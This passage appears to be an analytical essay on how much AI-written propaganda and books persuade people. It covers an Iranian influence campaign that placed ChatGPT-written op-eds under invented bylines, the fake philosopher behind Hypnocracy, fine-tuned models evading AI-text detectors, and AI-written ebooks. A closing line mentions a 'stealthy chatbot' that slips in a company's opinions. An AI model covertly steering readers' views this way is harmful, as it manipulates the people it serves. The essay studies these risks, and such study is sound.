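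David Adlerstein, the *Star*'s editor, doesn't normally run PeaceVoice's columns because his part of Florida is strongly Republican. He made an exception because he found this one thought-provoking and not a strident attack on President Trump. He didn't check where the column came from or who wrote it, because he had dealt with PeaceVoice for so long. Tom Hastings, PeaceVoice's founding director, said the piece had seemed authentic. He considered it legitimate criticism of the war and found nothing in it especially favourable to Iran.

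Both men judged the text, but neither seems to have confirmed that Hoskins existed. Adlerstein took PeaceVoice's name as a reason to trust the author, and the newspaper's name then gave the *Star*'s readers another reason. The column looked more trustworthy at each step, although nobody had learned more about its author.

There were some clues that the columnists were fake. OpenAI's verification tool indicates that the company's software generated the author's photograph. Screenshots released by OpenAI show that Instagram listed Hoskins's account as based in Iran. An editor who looked up the profile might have become suspicious, but only some of the seven had social media accounts.

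Larger newsrooms have made the same mistake. In 2025, *Business Insider* and *Wired* withdrew a series of articles by "Margaux Blanchard", which an AI had apparently written. By contrast, none of the outlets in the Iranian campaign appeared to be a major mainstream news organisation, according to CNN's reporting in Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*. OpenAI could trace the Hoskins articles to users in Iran, but the *Post* said it wasn't clear who, or what, was behind Blanchard's, so we can't tell whether they were meant to influence opinion or just to earn a freelance fee.

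### How OpenAI graded the campaign

OpenAI rated the campaign's spread on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels and is associated with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. In the table below, the descriptions of levels 1 and 6 follow Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), level 2 follows Engadget's *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT*, and level 3 follows the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The descriptions of levels 4 and 5 are based on OpenAI's reasons for its October grades.

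| Level | How far the operation spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stayed within one platform or community | Posts about technology and tariffs, linked to China |
| 2 | It used several platforms, but few real people passed it on | Iranian fake news sites, 2024 |
| 3 | It used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences | A fake research institute, 2026 |
| 4 | It got material into established media outlets | The Bogus Bylines articles |
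| 5 | It prompted public comment by politicians | A Russian operation, 2026 |
| 6 | It led to a change in policy or to action such as violence | – |

The same Iranian operators also posted social media comments about the war, and OpenAI rated that activity only level 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

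The earlier Iranian operation at level 2 had also used ChatGPT to write articles, but published them on five websites that only pretended to be news outlets. The Bogus Bylines operators placed their articles in real outlets, which gave them access to those outlets' existing audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which a Chinese actor used AI to write long anti-American articles and placed them in mainstream Latin American news outlets.

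OpenAI gave the Russian operation its highest grade to date, although the operation used AI mainly to write reports to superiors. Its operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report about one event prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The hoax needed little AI-written text but provoked a politician, which the Iranian articles are not known to have done.

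The scale ranks operations by where their material spread, so a high grade doesn't imply a large audience. A video that ten million people watched on one platform could get a lower grade than a column in a weekly paper with 2,000 readers.

### From publication to readers

Neither OpenAI nor the outlets appear to have released page views for the articles. The largest audience figure is for *Middle East Monitor*, a London-based site with nearly two million Facebook followers. Some outlets promoted the articles on their social media accounts, but most followers don't see every post, and fewer open the link. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian report that draws on NBC News, says the articles often attracted few comments or reactions.

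The total of nearly 100 articles also overstates the campaign's success with editors. It includes syndicated copies, which may have needed little separate scrutiny. Some pieces appeared in the community section of the progressive American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without prior staff review. *Middle East Monitor* alone published at least 21 of the articles, about a fifth of the total, under four of the names.

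A generous guess is that each of 100 articles had 5,000 readers and nobody read more than one. The campaign would then have reached 500,000 people, the audience assumed earlier for a single op-ed in a major newspaper. The real number was probably much lower, because regular visitors to *Middle East Monitor* could have seen many of the campaign's 21 articles there.

### From readers to changed opinions

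Those who did read the articles may have found them as persuasive as any other op-ed, because an unfamiliar outlet's name made little difference in Peterson and Allamong's experiments. But many readers of Daily Kos and *Middle East Monitor*, which describes itself as supporting the Palestinian cause, probably already opposed the war.

The *Star* gave the campaign an audience with more people left to persuade, but that audience was tiny. Gulf County, which includes Port St. Joe, has about 15,000 residents. If all of them had read the column and it had raised agreement by 20 percentage points, as the Cato op-eds did, it would have persuaded 3,000 people, or about 0.001 per cent of American adults.

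The only reported reaction from a reader of the *Star* is a letter to the editor, which Adlerstein said was unusual for an opinion piece on a national subject. Somebody cared enough to reply, but people also write to newspapers when they disagree, so the letter isn't evidence that the column changed anyone's mind.

Hiding the column's origin may have made it more persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings of political bias weakened ChatGPT's effect. Americans would probably also have discounted a column against the war if they had known it came from a paid campaign run from Iran, even if its arguments were sound. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same column with either Hoskins's false biography or a true account of its origin.

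The operators' own reports are no help in measuring the campaign's effect. CNA says the operators calculated their social media impact deceptively, possibly to make themselves look more effective. If this was influence for hire, the client may have overestimated the campaign's success more than anyone else did.

### What the responses could prevent

OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities. It already blocked access from Iran, but the operators had disguised their location. Bans may slow such a group down, but the group can open new accounts or switch to another company's model. OpenAI announced these bans about 15 months after the first article appeared.

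OpenAI could connect seven apparently unrelated writers to one operation, which no single editor could do. *ChatGPT, folosit într-o campanie de propagandă iraniană* (Moise, 2026) lists all seven names, so any editor can now search an archive for them. OpenAI also contacted Hastings directly. Such a warning can limit the damage, but it comes after publication.

Hastings tightened PeaceVoice's existing ban on AI, but a ban relies on contributors being honest, and these were not. Software that detects AI text would have been an imperfect substitute, since it also flags the work of real people who use AI to draft. Hastings will also require Hoskins to discuss any further article he submits in a video call first, which deals more directly with the problem of fake contributors.

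It makes sense for PeaceVoice to do these checks, because checking an author once would protect every newspaper it supplies. A weekly with a small staff could then ask its suppliers how they vet authors, which would take less time than vetting each author itself. Adlerstein is considering an explicit AI policy for the *Star*, but it might not have stopped this column, because he dealt with PeaceVoice and not with the supposed author.

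Confirming that an author exists doesn't reveal who is paying for the work. The Russian operation ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, that employed real people in Latin America. OpenAI believes they did their research in good faith, without knowing they were working for Russians. Any of them could have passed an identity check, so an editor would also have had to ask who funded and ran the think tank.

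*Middle East Monitor* took the articles down and is reviewing how it handles submissions. KJZZ reported that the Daily Kos posts were still up, but Infobae reported that the site had removed them. Daily Kos probably took them down between the two reports. People who read an article before it was removed may never learn that its author was invented.

Daily Kos already had a rule against pretending to be someone else. Enforcing it before publication would mean checking the identity of everyone who posts, which would change the character of an open forum. Its founder, Markos Moulitsas, was more worried about trust among the members, some of whom already accuse others of being bots for disagreeing with them. Exposing a real campaign makes such accusations more believable, so genuine opponents of the war may find it harder to be taken seriously.

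Stricter identity checks could also exclude writers with good reasons to hide their names, such as an Iranian dissident whose family still lives in Tehran. An editor can avoid this by privately confirming the author's identity and printing the column under a pen name, with a note telling readers that the name is not real.

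## Books written by AI

An earlier fake author, Jianwei Xun, was more successful than the Iranian operators' fake columnists. Xun was supposedly a young thinker from Hong Kong living in Berlin, but Andrea Colamedici, an Italian philosopher, made Xun's book with ChatGPT and Claude and credited himself only as its translator. Tlon, the Italian publisher Colamedici co-founded, released the book, a philosophical essay called *Ipnocrazia* (*Hypnocracy*), on 15 January 2025. *Ipnocrazia* argues that modern power works less by suppressing the truth than by multiplying stories until people can't tell what is real, and it calls Donald Trump and Elon Musk the "high priests" of this system.

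### How much of *Hypnocracy* was human work

Colamedici told La Nación (2025) that he began by developing ideas from his earlier books. He then asked both models to challenge his claims, argued with them, and used each model's answers to challenge the other's. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, he estimates that AI generated about 40 per cent of the early drafts, which he then selected from, merged and refined. He told El Cronista that he couldn't say whether he or the models had come up with the word "hypnocracy". He also said that AI writes nonsense if you ask it for a whole book, but is extraordinarily good at finding problems in a draft.

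*Hypnocracy* is weak evidence that a model can write a serious book, because a professional author chose the subject, supplied the first ideas and decided what to keep. He thinks he could have written a similar book alone. One commenter on Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* (2025) wondered whether a human had actually written the text, since the translators hadn't noticed anything odd about it.

Nearly everything known about the process comes from Colamedici, who isn't a fully reliable witness. He told El Cronista that he had invented only a name for Xun, not a life story. But Limón (2025), in *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, quotes an online profile that gave Xun a background at "Dublin University" and years of consulting for global institutions. Colamedici also invented a literary agent, Sarah Horowitz, to deal with journalists and publishers.

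### Its reception before and after the disclosure

Many intellectuals took the book seriously. In *Svegliarsi dall'Ipnocrazia*, Cimatti (2025) welcomed Xun as someone who was at last neither complaining about AI nor terrified of it. *Le Figaro* interviewed Xun, and a speaker used the book's main idea at a conference in Cannes, which *El País* then covered. The French journal *Le Grand Continent* printed a 20-page essay under Xun's name.

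It is less clear how many other people read it. Capra (2026), in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, calls it an immediate bestseller, but the first printing was 70 numbered copies. El Cronista reports three reprints in a month without giving their size.

On 4 April 2025, Sabina Minardi of the Italian magazine *L'Espresso* revealed that Xun was an invention. Limón reports that she discovered this after repeatedly trying to interview Xun, whereas Colamedici says she had been in on the plan since December. Le Grand Continent's *Vivons-nous à l’ère de l’hypnocratie ?* (2025) mentions that the journal published its own interview revealing this on the same day, which suggests that Colamedici coordinated at least the final timing.

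*El País* withdrew its article, but the director of *L'Espresso* asked whether the AI's role mattered if the ideas had started a real debate. Capra found verdicts ranging from intellectual fraud to brilliant cultural experiment. In *Authored Intelligence*, Cooley (2025) argues that the affair showed that people were more disturbed by AI taking over authorship than by the media manipulation the book warned about.

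After the disclosure, *Purple Magazine* printed another essay under Xun's name, Xun's *hypnocracy* (2025), with a note explaining who had created him, and Colamedici wrote a second Xun book. Much of the first book's fame probably came from the exposure. The publisher's page, Tlon's *Hypnocracy* (2025), lists headlines from *The New York Times*, *Le Monde* and *Wired* that are all about the fake author, although it describes the three publications as discussing the book's ideas from the start.

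Limón writes that publishing the book without an AI label broke EU law. That seems wrong, because the AI Act's labelling rule for text did not apply until August 2026.

As evidence of the book's influence, Colamedici cites commentators who began using "hypnocracy" to interpret the communication strategies of leaders such as Trump, Giorgia Meloni and Javier Milei, and the word's entry in the French Wiktionary. But people can repeat a new word without having read the book or changed their minds. Many people who bought a book attacking Trump and Musk probably disliked both already. The book's author also ran the company that published it, an advantage most AI-written manuscripts would lack.

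### Imitations of famous authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes a better-controlled test of AI prose. Twenty-eight writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The writers and models received the same instructions, which consisted of 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

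The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut each book into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had a model describe what happened in each one. Each fine-tuned copy learned to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words.

The MFA writers and 516 college-educated readers compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

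| | Instructions only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, MFA writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written, other readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, MFA writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, other readers | 51% | 80% |

The first column is converted from the paper's odds ratios. Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference, apparently in part because it removed clichés and other features typical of chatbot prose. It also made the passages hard to detect. The AI detector Pangram identified 97 per cent of the AI passages written from instructions alone, but only 3 per cent of those written by the fine-tuned models.

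The comparison somewhat favours the fine-tuned models, because they had trained on everything an author had published, while the human writers worked from 20 excerpts. Imitation is also an unusual task for people who have spent years developing their own style. But the models date from 2024, and current ones may well write better.

### Why liking a passage isn't the same as being persuaded by a book

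Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which passage was better written but did not ask whether it had changed anyone's opinion. A reader can admire a columnist's prose and still reject its arguments. Conversely, the AI messages in Bai and colleagues' experiments persuaded people even though they seemed less original than the human ones.

Another problem is that a 450-word passage is only 0.5% of the length of a 90,000-word book. Writing one doesn't require keeping an argument consistent over twelve chapters, avoiding repeated anecdotes or getting hundreds of facts right. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledged that the models of the time couldn't sustain a long narrative without human help, though they expected this to change.

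Good prose could still help indirectly. More people may finish a well-written book, and in Green and Brock's experiments, reducing readers' absorption in a story weakened its effect on their beliefs. Researchers could test this by giving people a whole book in two versions with the same facts and arguments, one in plain prose and one in the style readers preferred, and measuring their opinions afterwards.

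### How many AI-written books appear, and who reads them

Book sales are a rough test of whether people choose to read full-length AI writing. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) estimates that new English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to over 300,000 a month in late 2025. According to FlowingData (2026), Amazon told *The New York Times* that its own data showed less growth, but would not share the data.

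Reimers and Waldfogel ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 titles. The share with AI text was close to zero until 2022, reached 30 per cent during 2023 and passed 60 per cent during 2025. Books with AI text averaged 5.9 customer ratings, compared with 81.9 for the others. Much of that gap exists because older books have had longer to collect ratings. Among books of the same category and age, those with AI text received about 61 per cent fewer ratings.

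AI-written fiction sells better than those averages suggest. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked the full text of 14,419 self-published novels for AI-written passages and matched the novels to sales records. Books in which more than a quarter of the text appeared to be AI-written made up 20 per cent of titles but only 12.1 per cent of early sales, and on average each sold about half as many copies as a book with no AI text. However, their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026, and one of them sold 80,431 copies.

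If that novel had changed its readers' opinions as much as *The Omnivore's Dilemma* changed the Pennsylvania freshmen's, it would have persuaded about 18,500 people (80,431 × 23 per cent), or 0.007 per cent of American adults. This estimate is on the high side, because few romances or thrillers make a political argument.

Non-fiction is more relevant to public opinion. Originality.ai, a company that checks the origin of texts, judged that AI had probably written 77 per cent of 844 new books in Amazon's "Success" category, according to PPC Land. Those books averaged 26 reviews, compared with 129 for the human-written ones. Reimers and Waldfogel found that monthly releases in politics and social sciences peaked in 2025 at 2.3 times their 2022 peak, and that the category's AI share was the ninth lowest of 30. But their readership averages combine all the categories, so they don't show how many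 people read the AI-written political titles. *Hypnocracy*, a political book written partly by AI, clearly found some readers, but Tlon's page gives no sales figure.

All these counts depend on detectors, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that their accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced. Detectors could easily miss a book written by a model fine-tuned on a good author's work.

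### What Amazon and publishers require

Authors who publish through Amazon must tell the company if AI generated the text, even if they edited it heavily. They don't have to report using AI only for assistance. Amazon doesn't pass this information on to customers, and none of the 14,419 novels in Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues' study disclosed whether it contained AI text. Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon had limited each user to three new titles a day, or more than 1,000 a year, with exceptions on request.

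Traditional publishers have more to lose from publishing AI-written books. In 2026, Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found it to be largely AI-generated. Publishers also have a commercial reason to insist on human authors, because the US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a person has determined enough of the expression. Competitors could freely copy a successful book that didn't meet this standard, though a propagandist wouldn't object to that.

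### A known author who drafts with AI

AI could influence opinion through an established author's books if it wrote more persuasive drafts than the author and the author's readers still bought the books. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 mostly self-published authors, 45 per cent of whom used AI in their work. New York Focus found that politicians also use AI for op-eds.

However, books with AI text may sell less well. Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author and found that those with AI text attracted about 35 per cent fewer ratings in 2023. Their figures imply a gap of roughly 30 per cent by 2025. Authors may use AI mainly for books they care less about, so AI might not be the cause of the gap.

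If it were, the loss of readers could easily outweigh better arguments. By the earlier estimate, a book that sells 500,000 copies persuades 115,000 people. Suppose an AI draft is 10 per cent more persuasive, raising agreement by 25.3 percentage points instead of 23, but sells 30 per cent fewer copies:

350,000 × 25.3% ≈ 89,000 people.

With 30 per cent fewer readers, the AI draft would have to be 43 per cent more persuasive to have the same overall effect (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). The loss of readers may shrink, since the gap in ratings is narrowing, and it may be smaller for famous authors, who have loyal readers. Even with no loss, the benefit would be limited to whatever AI adds beyond a good ghost-writer.

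### A flood of minor titles

Thousands of little-read books could together reach many people if each had different readers. One author, identified as "Coral Hart", reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per title. At that rate, a campaign would need 2,000 books to match the sales of one big political bestseller, and a single account publishing three a day would take nearly two years to publish that many. Political tracts by unknown authors would probably sell fewer copies each, because romance readers buy far more books than most people.

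The books would also compete with each other. In Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues' sample, the number of titles selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold in three years, while revenue grew only ninefold.

A flood of AI-written books might affect public opinion more by hiding other people's books than by persuading readers. In the genres and months with the least AI text, novels without any AI text held about 88 per cent of the top sales positions in the sample, compared with 63 per cent in those with the most. This is a correlation, so AI text may not have caused the difference. Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors have been publishing more books since 2024, but each book could still be earning less. A campaign could try to hide a critical book among dozens of similar titles, although readers who knew its title or author would still find it.

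### A different book for every reader

A model could also write a separate book for each person, using examples from their job and answering only the objections they have. That would give a book some of the advantages of a conversation. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon put the cost of generating 100,000 words at about $3, not counting editing. At that rate, a book for each of 2.5 million people, 1 per cent of American adults, would cost about $7.5 million.

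AI-written books tailored to each reader could change many minds only if people wanted them, read hours of unchecked text, and responded to the tailoring. The last condition is doubtful, because personalisation made little difference in the *Science* study's conversations. It might matter more in a book, where it could leave out whole chapters that a reader doesn't need.

Tailored books would also lose the audience that an ordinary book reaches through reviews, interviews and friends. A reviewer can't discuss a book that only one person has read, and two friends can't argue about it if their copies make different cases. As estimated earlier, an ordinary book could change more minds in that second-hand audience than among its own readers.

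People would be most likely to read a tailored book if they had asked for it. But they would then choose the subject and could choose the point of view, so the book might mostly confirm what they already think. A company that wanted to promote its own opinions would have to slip them in, as Kalla's stealthy chatbot did, though a book would offer far more room to do so.
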